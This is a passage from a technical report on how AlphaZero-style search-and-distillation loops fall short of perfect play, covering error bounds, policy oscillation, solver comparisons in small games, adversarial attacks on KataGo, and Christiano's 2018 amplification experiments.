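They tested the method in MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero that learns the rules of its environment instead of being given them. On a 9 by 9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations a move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, ordinary MuZero failed with four or fewer. The advantage disappears when search is plentiful. With 400 simulations a move, the Gumbel versions did about as well as the originals in full-size Go and chess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes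 a guarantee like the Gumbel version's as unusual among variants of tree search, which people often use mainly as heuristics.

The guarantee holds only if the search evaluates actions correctly. If it rates a losing move at 0.9, the same procedure shifts play towards that move. Unexamined moves are also risky, because their assigned value is only an average. If the search examines only the two worthless moves in the three-move example, the training target gives more than 99% of the probability to the third move, assuming an exact average of 0.2 and the scaling that Danihelka and colleagues used for Go. That is right here, but if the average were an overestimate, the third move could be worthless or worse. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that such an error could be catastrophic where one bad move ends the game. It therefore keeps the full target for training but plays only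 moves that the search has examined.

To handle inaccurate values, Oren and colleagues estimate how uncertain each value is and give uncertain ones less influence on the new policy. An action's advantage is the amount by which its value exceeds the policy's average. Their method multiplies the measured advantage by τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ is the typical size of true advantages and σ (here a number, not the function above) is the typical measurement error. If both are 0.1, a measured advantage of 0.10 counts as 0.05. If σ is 0.3 instead, it counts as 0.01. They prove that policy updates of this kind converge to the optimal policy in a dynamic-programming setting, and report better results when they add the method to Gumbel AlphaZero in chess and 9 by 9 Go. The derivation assumes that errors average to zero.

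Neither method removes the trap in the D-chain. With two moves and two simulations, the Gumbel search always examines both moves. If the current policy leaves at every decision, the correct values under that policy are 0.90 for staying once and 0.95 for leaving. These values contain no error to discount, and moving probability towards leaving satisfies the guarantee. Staying becomes better at the first decision only after the policy has improved at the later ones.

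## What happens when the distilled model is inexact

In the D-chain, the network copied the search exactly and the loop still settled on the wrong move. Real networks also copy inexactly, for three reasons. The model class may not contain the policy that the search found. Training may rarely cover the situations on which the result depends. Finite data and imperfect optimisation also leave some error, even in a suitable model on familiar situations. A larger model can help when the class is too small, and more data can shrink the leftover error, but neither corrects errors in situations that training never covers. Each round's errors feed into the next round's search, so their effect also depends on the loop.

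### A model that receives only odd or even

Suppose that in the stone-taking game, where players remove one or two stones and try to take the last one, a model's only input is whether the pile is odd or even. Among piles of 4 to 9 stones, the player to move can win from four:

| Pile | Model's input | Winning move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | even | take one |
| 5 | odd | take two |
| 7 | odd | take one |
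| 8 | even | take two |

Any fixed rule has one move for even piles and one for odd piles. Its move for even piles is right for a pile of either 4 or 8 stones, but not both, and its move for odd piles is right for either 5 or 7. The rule gets exactly two of these four piles right, however long training lasts. Choosing at random also gets two right on average. The pattern repeats every six stones.

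The model's value estimates are no more useful. Suppose training visits all six piles equally often and records the result under best play. Two of the three even piles and two of the three odd piles are wins, and the others are losses, so the best single estimate is +1/3 for every pile.

*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) calls this kind of shortfall policy approximation error. The improved policy lies outside the model class, so even the best model in the class cannot match it. The paper distinguishes this from estimation error, which comes from learning with a limited sample. Extra layers would not reduce the approximation error here, because the input lacks the information that matters. If the input were the remainder after dividing the pile by three, a tiny model could play perfectly.

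A deep search on top of the odd-or-even model can still play perfectly. A pile of eight can be played out in only 34 ways, and a search that follows them all finds the winning move whatever the model returns. Searching five moves ahead is enough, because the winner can force the game to end by then. Searching three moves ahead is not enough, because no line of play has ended and all the remaining piles have the same estimated value, so the search has no basis for choosing a move. With enough search, the amplified system is therefore optimal while the distilled model is not, and further rounds of training don't change this gap.

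### The residue from finite data

In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2024) work out how fast a student model's error shrinks as it copies a teacher from n examples, with S possible inputs and A possible answers. They measure the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the student's and the teacher's answer probabilities, averaged over inputs.

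With S inputs, A possible answers and n examples, the error shrinks like √(S·A/n) if each example shows one answer drawn from the teacher's probabilities, and like S/n if it shows all of those probabilities. For 10,000 inputs, ten answers and ten million examples, the errors are about 0.1 and 0.001, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. AlphaGo Zero's move targets are full sets of probabilities, while the targets for its value estimates are single game results.

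These rates apply to a student that learns each input separately, so its answers on inputs missing from the data are arbitrary. The analysis does not cover generalisation, which a Go network needs because new positions come up in almost every game. The average error can also be small even when errors in rare situations are large.

### The classical error bound

Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis gave the classical bound on what such errors can do in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. Let δ be the largest error of the value estimates in any situation. Let ε be the most that the improvement step falls short of the best one-step lookahead using those estimates. As the number of rounds grows, the loss compared with optimal play eventually comes down to at most

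(ε + 2γδ) / (1 − γ)²

in every situation, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 0.99, δ is 0.01 and the improvement step is exact, so ε is 0. The bound is then 198. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, values can only range from 0 to 100, so even the worst policy satisfies the bound. For the bound to be 1, the value estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.00005 everywhere.

*Contractive Models* derives the bound from what can happen in a single round:

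new loss ≤ γ · old loss + (ε + 2γδ) / (1 − γ).

If the value estimates are too high by δ after a bad action and too low by δ after a good one, the bad action can look as good as the good one even though it is worse by 2γδ. With the numbers above, this difference is 0.0198. The new policy may repeat the mistake at every step, for a total loss of up to 0.0198/(1 − 0.99) = 1.98. Each later round keeps at most 99% of the previous loss and can add another 1.98, so the loss can approach 1.98/(1 − 0.99) = 198.

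If the loop settles on one policy, the chapter proves a much smaller bound, (ε + 2γδ)/(1 − γ). This is 1.98 in the example, less than 2% of the range of values. The larger bound matters when the policy keeps changing.

### A problem that reaches the bound

The larger bound is tight, meaning that some problem reaches it in the limit. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) works through such a problem from the 1996 book. The situations are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and nothing more happens once the player reaches 1. From any higher number, the player either moves down by one without penalty or stays and incurs a penalty. The best policy always moves, so its loss is zero. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the penalty for staying rises from about 0.02 at situation 2 towards 1.98 as the number grows.

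Suppose the current policy wrongly stays at situation k and moves everywhere else. Let the value estimates be 0.01 too low at k, 0.01 too high at k + 1, and correct elsewhere. Lookahead then corrects the mistake at k, but at k + 1 staying and moving have equal estimated value, so the new policy may stay there. If it does, the mistake moves up one place, where the penalty is higher. A player who starts where the policy is wrong loses 1.98 at situation 2, 3.94 at situation 3 and about 125 at situation 100. The loss approaches 198 as the mistake moves further up.

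The errors in this example are small, but they fall in the worst possible places and move every round. The example shows that no better guarantee is possible from δ and ε alone. It does not predict what a typical program will do, because ordinary training errors are unlikely to follow such a pattern. Wagner (2013) notes in *Optimistic policy iteration and natural actor-critic* that researchers question the practical value of these bounds because they allow very bad solutions.

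Scherrer and Lesner find that using old policies as well as the latest one improves the guarantee. In their method, the player chooses the first move with the latest policy, the second with the one before it, and so on. The bound falls to 2γδ/(1 − γ), or 1.98 in the example. The player stays once under the latest policy and then moves on under the previous one, so it incurs the penalty once instead of forever. However, the program has to store all its past policies.

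Deeper search also limits the damage from poor value estimates. *Contractive Models* considers a player who plans m moves by exact lookahead, uses estimated values at the end, and carries out all m moves before planning again. The loss is at most 2γᵐ/(1 − γᵐ) times the largest gap between those estimates and the values of optimal play. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198 for one move and about 1.15 for 100 moves. The chapter gives no similar bound for a player who replans at every move, as AlphaZero does.

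### Situations that training rarely visits

The classical bound depends on the largest error in any situation, which a program that learns from samples usually can't control. Other bounds use the average error over the training data instead. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives one of the form

eventual loss ≤ 2γ · C / (1 − γ)² × average error.

The constant C compares the situations that play can reach with those that training visits. It is large, meaning coverage is poor, when play can often reach a situation that training rarely visits.

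*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares how much coverage different methods need. The standard method needs a training distribution that covers every position that any sequence of policies could reach, which is a severe condition in a game like Go. Suppose the opponent's replies are fixed and the player can reach N different positions after some number of moves. For each position, some sequence of policies reaches it with certainty. The training distribution must give at least one of these positions a probability of 1/N or less, so the corresponding coverage constant is at least N. The averaged bound then guarantees nothing either.

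Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, moves only part of the way towards the improved policy in each round. Its guarantee requires training to cover only the situations an optimal policy visits, so it can hold where the standard guarantee fails. The method may also need many more rounds. For an improvement error of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formulas in Scherrer's comparison give about 10,000 rounds instead of 460, ignoring constant factors. Nobody knows in advance which situations an optimal policy visits, so the designer still has to guess where to train. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses coverage constants to prove that a variant of AlphaGo Zero's loop is nearly optimal.

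A problem with five situations, from Young and Sutton (2020), *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, shows why coverage matters. From the start, A, going left leads to B and then D, and going right leads to C and then E. The left path is worth 0 in total and the right path is worth 2. The model has to assign the same value to B and E, and the same value to C and D. In each round, it learns the values along the current policy's path, and the new policy then chooses at A by comparing the estimates for B and C.

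Young and Sutton change only the order of the rewards along each path, and get three different results:

| True values of B and D | True values of C and E | Estimates of B and C after playing left | Estimates of B and C after playing right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | The policy switches every round |
| 0 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | The policy keeps its first path |
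| 0 and −1 | 2 and 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | The policy always ends on the left |

In all three cases the model can represent the best policy and value every situation on its path without error, but its estimate for the path not taken is wrong. While the policy goes left, training never visits C, so C gets whatever value D has. This does not contradict the classical bound, because δ includes the large errors on the other path.

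Better coverage would not be enough in the last case, because the model also needs the capacity to value the four situations separately. If training visits both paths equally often, the shared estimate is 1.5 for B and E and 0.5 for C and D, so the policy still goes left. Young and Sutton tested small neural networks on similar problems. Networks with four hidden units learned to perform well on all three problems, although very slowly on the last. With two hidden units, most of the 30 runs on the last problem ended with the inferior policy, and seven oscillated.

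### Policies that never settle

The first row of the table is an example of policy oscillation, in which a loop cycles among policies and never settles on one. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains it by dividing the possible settings of a model's parameters into regions, so that all the settings in a region lead to the same improved policy. Learning the values of that policy moves the parameters towards a target. If the target lies in another region, the policy changes when the parameters cross the boundary, and so does the target. Two regions are enough for an endless cycle if each one's target lies in the other.

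Exact policy iteration never cycles in this way. It can settle only at the optimal values because, as *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) notes, no other values lie in their own region. Approximation changes where the targets lie. It can also produce chattering, in which the parameters converge to a boundary while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the policies in a cycle need not be good and that there is often no way to check how far they are from optimal.

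Wagner's paper includes an example in which both policies in the cycle are worse than a mixture of the two. A player faces two situations that look identical. In the first, going right ends the game with a reward of 0, while going left leads to the second. There, going left ends the game with a reward of 1/4 and going right ends it with a reward of 1. Since the player can't tell the situations apart, the best policy goes left with probability 2/3, for an average reward of 1/3.

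Suppose the player always goes left. Both situations then occur equally often, and going left is worth 1/4 on average, while going right is worth 1/2. The improved policy therefore always goes right. Under that policy only the first situation occurs, where a single move to the left would lead to a reward of 1, so the next policy always goes left again. The loop alternates forever between a policy worth 1/4 and one worth 0.

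One remedy is a soft policy, which chooses the action with the higher estimated value more often but not always. With enough softness the loop converges, but it cannot converge to the best policy here. At the best mixture, the advantage of going left in the first situation cancels the advantage of going right in the second. Both actions then have the same average value, so a soft rule chooses each half the time, and the next policy is worth about 0.31 instead of 0.33.

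Wagner proves that, for a large family of soft methods whose value estimates are linear in the parameters, the only optimal policy that can be a fixed point is one that chooses uniformly at random. Making the policy less soft brings the fixed point closer to the optimum but may restore the oscillation. He says the loss may be negligible in practice. The theorem does not directly apply to AlphaZero, because these methods build each new policy from value estimates alone, while AlphaZero's search also starts from the network's current move probabilities. Wagner also shows that methods that gradually adjust the existing policy instead of rebuilding it can avoid the conflict and, under standard assumptions, converge to an optimum, though possibly only a local one.

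### Whether errors build up over rounds

The single-round inequality shows that old losses fade as new ones arrive, so small errors in each round need not add up without limit. In the stone game, an exact loop eventually removes an isolated mistake. Suppose the table of values is correct for piles up to 21, and one faulty round records a pile of three as a win. The next round corrects that entry but uses the wrong value to compute the entries for four and five, so it wrongly records both as losses. The round after that corrects four and five but records six as a win. The mistake reaches nine two rounds later and eventually reaches 21. The next round removes it, 13 rounds after it appeared.

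The odd-or-even model's mistakes are permanent because its input never changes. Errors from finite data may differ from round to round as new examples arrive, so later training can correct some and add others. More data per round makes these errors smaller but doesn't guarantee that the loop converges to the right policy, even if the model class contains the right values.

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) shows that approximation can trap learning at a suboptimal policy or in an oscillation between suboptimal policies. These traps do not occur when a table stores each value separately. One example has two situations and two actions, and uses a variant of DQN, a method that learns action values from stored experience and sometimes acts at random to explore. The model had two adjustable parameters and could represent the optimal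 values exactly. Three runs began with the same parameters and a nearly optimal policy. One converged to the optimal policy, one to a worse policy, and one ended up oscillating between two worse policies. The paper's theory covers methods without tree search, so it doesn't show how often AlphaZero would meet such traps.

Larger networks do not necessarily make the policy more stable either. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* finds that a network's preferred actions change more during training when it has more or wider layers. According to the paper, oscillation is unlikely to be the cause, because these larger networks should be able to represent the values accurately.

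Whether the loop corrects an error can also depend on whether the model overrates or underrates an action. The policy tries actions the model overrates, and training then corrects their values, but it avoids actions the model underrates and may never collect the data needed to correct them. Both happen in the last row of Young and Sutton's table. After the policy plays right, the model overrates B at 3, so the policy goes left and training corrects B's value to 0. But the model now estimates C at −1 instead of 2, and the policy never goes right again. Exploration can bring C back into the data, but in this example a model that must give C and D the same value would still rate the left path higher.

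## How trained game players compare with perfect play

A program can beat every human opponent and still fail to win games that a perfect player would win. Perfect play means choosing a move that keeps the best achievable result in every legal position. Nobody has solved full-size Go, so researchers can't check whether a program plays it perfectly. In smaller games, an exact solver can find the right moves for any position, and researchers can compare a trained program's moves with them. In a 2026 comparison, programs trained by AlphaZero's method fell well short of perfect play in two such games, although the same method has produced perfect results in a few others.

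### Connect Four and Chomp against a solver

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested the method on Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. The player who moves first can force a win, but only by starting in the centre column. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

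For each version of the training, three separately trained copies played a total of 60 games against themselves, and a solver marked each move right or wrong. In Chomp, it marked only moves from won positions, because no move is right in a lost one. It also marked moves in a small sample of positions reached by random play. In the table, "plain" means ordinary AlphaZero training and "solver-labelled" means training that also uses the solver's answers.

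| Game and training | Games without an error | Moves matching the solver | Sampled positions matching the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, plain | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 33 of 56 (58.9%) |
| Connect Four, solver-labelled | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Chomp 9×10, plain | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 (50.0%) |
| Chomp 9×10, solver-labelled | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 (100%) |
| Chomp 10×11, plain | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 (40.0%) |
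| Chomp 10×11, solver-labelled | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

Plain AlphaZero never played an error-free game. In Chomp, it got the first move wrong in all 120 games. A winning first move is hard to find by chance, since there are only two on the 90-square board and one on the 110-square board. Play improves during a game as fewer squares remain. In a 10×11 game that Kong and colleagues print in full, the first three moves are errors, and every later move from a winning position is correct.

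The Connect Four percentages use a stricter standard than perfect play in the sense used here, because the solver's score also depends on speed. A winning move scores higher the sooner it wins, and a losing move scores higher the longer it delays defeat. Only moves with the highest score count as matches, so a slower win counts as an error. In the one plain Connect Four game printed in full, the solver marks eight of the 39 moves as errors. Three of these leave the result unchanged: one wins more slowly than necessary, and two hasten a defeat that was already certain. The other five turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

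The test is also lenient in one respect. Ten of the 39 moves came in positions where every legal move had the same score, so the program could not make an error. Without those moves, it matched the solver on 21 of 29, or 72%. The aggregate figures do not separate errors that change the result from those that don't, but they show that the first marked error came, on average, at about the second move. An error on the first move always changes the result, because the centre column has the lowest score that still counts as a win, and any lower-scoring move gives up that win.

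How far these results apply to AlphaZero in general depends largely on training length. Kong and colleagues trained on 14,000 games of Connect Four and 7,000 for each Chomp board, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its shorter run. They call the plain programs strong players, but they evaluated them against a solver, not in matches with people or other programs. They also kept the amount of search fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether deeper search would have prevented the errors. They describe the work as a diagnostic case study of two small games.

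### Lost positions with winning labels

Kong and colleagues suggest that self-play corrupts its own training data. Because AlphaZero labels every position with the final result of its game, a lost position gets a winning label if the opponent later makes a mistake and loses. Value estimates learned from these labels then misdirect the search, which causes mistakes in the next games.

In the printed Connect Four game, this would make 21 of the 39 labels wrong. The first player opens in a column that loses under perfect play, but wins because the second player errs later. Five positions that were lost for the player to move would be labelled as wins, seven won positions would be labelled as losses, and nine positions that are draws under perfect play would be labelled as wins or losses. This was a test game, but training labels its games in the same way.

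These labels are wrong about best play, but they correctly record the results of the current policy playing itself, which policy iteration needs to evaluate that policy. In the stone game, the wrong labels do no lasting harm, because play becomes correct for the smallest piles first, and games from larger piles then produce correct labels. Wrong labels can therefore slow the loop without stopping it, as long as search, copying and coverage are good enough for the corrections to spread back to the opening.

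Kong and colleagues measured the problem by counting how often a player in a lost position went on to win. For plain AlphaZero, this happened in 14.4% of lost positions in Connect Four, but only 3.1% and 4.3% on the two Chomp boards, where the programs matched the solver less often. Solver-labelled training greatly improved play on 9×10 Chomp, but the figure rose to 14.0%. They accept that the data don't show a simple relationship.

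The count also leaves out won positions that are labelled as losses. In the printed 10×11 Chomp game, the first player twice gives up a winning position and then loses, so two won positions would be labelled as losses. This game adds nothing to the count because it has no lost position labelled as a win. The evidence shows that corrupted labels occur, but not that they caused the failure.

### Training on the solver's answers

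The solver-labelled version adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's move probabilities towards the solver's best moves. It leaves the search, self-play and value labels unchanged. On 10×11 Chomp, this raised the share of matching moves in full games from 47.4% to 100%.

A network of the same design can therefore represent a policy that, with search, wins from the opening position. The plain version must have failed on this board because of how the loop finds good moves and trains the network to play them, not because of what the network could represent. The experiment can't show whether more search, better coverage or longer training would have been enough, because the solver's answers make up for a lack of all three.

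The programs played sixty perfect games but chose a wrong move in six of the 35 sampled positions. A player that always wins from the opening visits only the positions its own good moves lead to, so its training games become concentrated there. Kong and colleagues suggest that the programs are unreliable in other positions because training rarely covers them.

On the 9×10 board the pattern is reversed. The program was right in every sampled position but made errors in 26 of the 60 games. These results are compatible. A game contained about 19 marked moves, so if each move had a 94.8% chance of being right and errors were independent, nearly two-thirds of the games would contain an error. A program that is right only 92% of the time could also get a perfect score on 34 positions.

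Solver labels helped less in Connect Four, where they delayed the average first error from about the second move to about the sixth. Kong and colleagues point out that a good move in Chomp often removes much of the board and simplifies what follows, while a single mistake in Connect Four can lose the game many moves later. Their method also needs a solver from the start, so it cannot show that the ordinary loop reaches perfect play on its own.

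### Nim and parity

Earlier work had found a similar failure in Nim, a game with a simple known solution. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, the player to move loses against perfect play exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. For example, heaps of 1, 4 and 5 counters are written 001, 100 and 101. The columns contain two, zero and two ones, so the player to move loses.

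In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards with five, six and seven heaps, which started at sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on. They gave it more search on the larger boards, up to 100 simulations a move with seven heaps. With five heaps, the network's preferred move was right much more often than a random choice, but with seven it was hardly better than random. On the largest board, the program's rating against its own earlier versions stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

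The network's value estimates had the right sign in 90% of positions with five heaps, more than 60% with six and about half with seven. Zhou and Riis take the last figure as evidence that the network was guessing. However, if all positions count equally, a network that always predicted a win would also be right in 90% of five-heap positions, because exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the largest heap makes the position lost, whatever the sizes of the other four. With seven heaps, the same prediction would be right at least 92% of the time. The network's move choices are therefore better evidence that learning broke down as the board grew.

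Zhou and Riis attribute the breakdown to parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Changing a single digit reverses the answer, so a network that has seen all but one digit has no basis for a guess. In Go or chess, by contrast, part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. Self-play adds to the difficulty because it produces many wrong labels early in training, and Zhou and Riis had found that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to guessing on strings of moderate length.

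They call this a representational bottleneck, but in this report's terms the model class may be sufficient. They chose a recurrent network because such networks can in theory compute parity exactly. Distillation failed because training did not find the weights that would have given the right answers.

To remedy this, Riis proposed in 2024 showing the network several recent positions instead of only the current one. In Nim, successive positions show how a heap has changed, which makes the relevant pattern easier to recover. Kong and colleagues tried the idea in Chomp with the last three positions. On the 9×10 board, their network matched the solver on 48.3% of moves, compared with 60.9% for the plain version. On the 10×11 board it matched on 46.3%, about the same as the plain version. They don't think this refutes the idea for Nim, because a move in Chomp removes a whole block of squares and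 a short history shows no comparably simple pattern.

### Games in which training reached perfect results

Zhou and Riis distinguish champions from experts. A champion gets the best achievable result against any opponent from the game's usual starting position. An expert chooses a correct move in every legal position. Only an expert plays perfectly in the sense of following an optimal policy.

In a variant of Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one, a program can always win as first player without knowing how to play similar positions. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of two. Every later move removes a single counter, so a program that has memorised only the first move wins every game in which it moves first. If there were 57 single counters instead of 100, the right first move would be to take just one from the heap of two. To choose correctly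 in every such position, the program must be able to tell whether the number of single counters is odd or even.

Plain AlphaZero seems to have become a champion of this kind on square Chomp boards. Kong and colleagues print one game on a 9×9 board and one on a 10×10 board, and in both the program matches the solver on every winning turn. It starts by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length. Whenever the opponent shortens one, the program shortens the other by the same amount. This strategy wins on every square board and avoids nearly all of the game's difficult positions. It doesn't work on other rectangular boards, because the row and column have different lengths. The evidence for square boards is limited to these two games and includes no sampled positions.

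The clearest success is in noughts and crosses. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games with 25 simulations a move. Each trained program then played 1,000 games against a perfect opponent, across five random seeds, and quickly reached the draw that perfect play gives. Repeated amplification and distillation therefore reached optimal play in this game, at least when the program used search and started from an empty board.

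Noughts and crosses is small enough that the researchers could check the network's value estimate for every legal position, and many were badly wrong. In some positions, the network confidently predicted a loss when the player to move could win. It sometimes gave the winning move a high probability in the same position, which can happen because AlphaZero's training objective doesn't require the value estimate and move probabilities to agree. The largest errors were in positions that training had rarely or never visited.

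A further experiment showed that these large value errors came mainly from poor coverage of positions in training. They almost disappeared when training games started from random legal positions, but this method is practical only in small games. For larger games, Grupen and colleagues changed the training in two ways. The program sometimes chose its move by comparing the value estimates of the positions one move ahead. It also trained on rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copies of positions, picking the copy whose value estimate differed most from the original's. In noughts and crosses, these changes cut the average squared difference between estimated and true values from 1.44 to 0.64 in rarely visited and unseen positions.

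In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a thesis that includes this work, Grupen (2023) adds that the network does not learn an optimal policy for playing without search. So even in noughts and crosses, amplification reaches perfect results but distillation does not. Search can make up for the network's errors in this game because it can follow most lines to the end, which it cannot do near the start of a long game.

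Grupen and colleagues trained on 7.5 million games of Connect Four, more than 500 times as many as Kong and colleagues used, but with only 50 simulations per move. They report that plain AlphaZero approached an optimal strategy, though more slowly than their modified version. The two studies do not directly conflict, because Grupen and colleagues judged play by game results and did not check each move with a solver. Training length could explain much of the difference between the findings.

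The longer training still left large errors in the program's value estimates. The researchers had the program play 100,000 games in which it chose the moves that its search rated lowest. In Connect Four, this revealed 52,768 positions near the end of the game where the value estimate had a squared error above 1. The average squared error in these positions was 2.36, or an error of about 1.5 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). A program that normally plays well is unlikely to enter these positions on its own, but an opponent may be able to steer the game there.

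More training does reduce some weaknesses in coverage. Trudeau and Bowling found that plain AlphaZero, with suitable settings, could eventually match the Connect Four win rate of their version with varied starting positions, but took longer. The varied starts made games shorter, which raised the number completed per training step from 147 to over 323 and gave the network more independent results to learn from. The opponents were tree-search programs with up to 1,000 times as much search per move, not a perfect player, so these win rates don't measure how close either version was to perfect play.

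### Forced wins that the search misses

More search does not always correct a misleading network. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program that follows AlphaZero's design. Zhou and Riis examined a position from one of its games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. White could force checkmate in five moves by starting with a quiet rook move. Leela's network gave this move a probability of 16.5% and gave a rook check 35.9%. The search had still not found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that the alpha-beta search in conventional programs would typically find it almost at once.

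*Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced mate after examining 60 million positions. Of those positions, 92.5% followed a single capture and 7.4% followed a check that the network had rated about half as likely to be best. The search kept returning to a line that looked good at first, as in the D-chain, where early exits look better than the path to the best reward. *Chess AI* also reports other cases in which Leela found the best line after examining far fewer positions than Stockfish.

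In both positions, a large but finite search failed to correct the network. In the rook example, the network's probabilities did not rule out the winning move, so in theory the search would find it with enough simulations. These examples show that Leela was imperfect in 2021, but two selected positions can't show how often it made such mistakes, and composed puzzles are unlike the games it trained on.

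### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

Go is the best evidence that superhuman play can be far from perfect, because Go programs are well established as stronger than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learns by self-play and tree search. Their adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it played Go so poorly that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned its method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

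In the main attack, the adversary lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo seems to misjudge how safe a ring-shaped group is, although human players can easily learn to see the danger. We can show that such play is imperfect without a solver. Under perfect play, at least one colour can always avoid defeat, so a perfect program that played each colour equally often would lose at most half its games against any opponent.

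Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers began using in December 2022, was to start a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained the attack. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary, but newly trained adversaries found variations of the attack that still worked. One beat a May 2024 version of KataGo in 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations a move, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in training.

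Another new adversary exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board prevented KataGo from capturing a stone in return. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations a move, but was less effective against deeper search. KataGo's network had the information it needed, because one of its inputs marks moves forbidden by this rule.

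For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each attacker it had played, usually in more than 95% of games, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 simulations. A separate adversary, which had never played the earlier defenders, was trained using less than 5% of the defender's training computation. It won 81% of games against the defender at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks harder.

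The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the program reached about the level of the best human players. An adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. The convolutional design is therefore an unlikely cause, although the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

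They consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays copies of itself may never encounter the kind of ring that would expose its mistake, because both sides misjudge it in the same way. Adding examples of these rings seems to be only part of the remedy, because the networks also failed to generalise from the rings they had seen to slightly different ones, which human players find equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues found that training against any one fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might remove the weakness. In their nine-round experiment, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

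## What happens when improved answers have no exact check

The results of finished games can correct a Go program's mistakes, but answers to open questions have no such result, so a person or a model has to judge them. The loop may then settle on whatever the judge accepts, much as Yudkowsky's imagined Go network settles on its own later output. Loops of this kind have improved models in experiments, but the improvement drew on knowledge that the designer, the judge or the model already had. Where researchers tracked several rounds, the improvement faded within two or three.

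### Amplification on tasks with known answers

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained a model without correct answers, on tasks where they could still compute those answers to measure progress. Each task gave the model a set of facts and asked questions about them. Besides following an item through a repeated permutation, the model had to:

- evaluate a variable at the end of a chain of up to 64 definitions,
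- add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern,
- find the distance between two points in a network of one-way links,
- find the label that belongs to a connected group of points.

H, the hand-written program that stood in for the person, could ask the model subquestions. It could also ask "primitive" questions, such as where a single application of the permutation sends an item, which immediately received correct answers. A second model learned to imitate how H split questions and combined answers, and then took over producing the training data.

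This arrangement needed few calls to H: 6,000 for the chain of definitions, 7,000 for the permutation and 24,000 for distances, the most of any task. Ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, but amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question because the system had to generate its own targets. Christiano and colleagues plot accuracy over time instead of listing final scores, but they describe the tasks as solved. The tasks started with 8 items and grew towards 64 whenever the model matched at least 85% of the amplified system's answers, which could themselves be wrong.

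Errors can build up with depth. The model was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model was one level shallower, because it needed several correct subanswers. If the model copies its targets correctly 99% of the time at each level and its errors are independent, it gets 99% of squares and cubes of the permutation right. A power between 32 and 63 lies five levels deep and depends on 31 correct copies, so accuracy there is 73%, or 97% if copying is 99.9% accurate. The training data doesn't show which answers are wrong, because the targets contain the same errors.

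The experiment succeeded because H and the primitive questions together determine the right answers, just as the rules of the stone game do by scoring the empty pile. The same induction shows that all the powers of the permutation are right if the single steps are right and every copy is exact.

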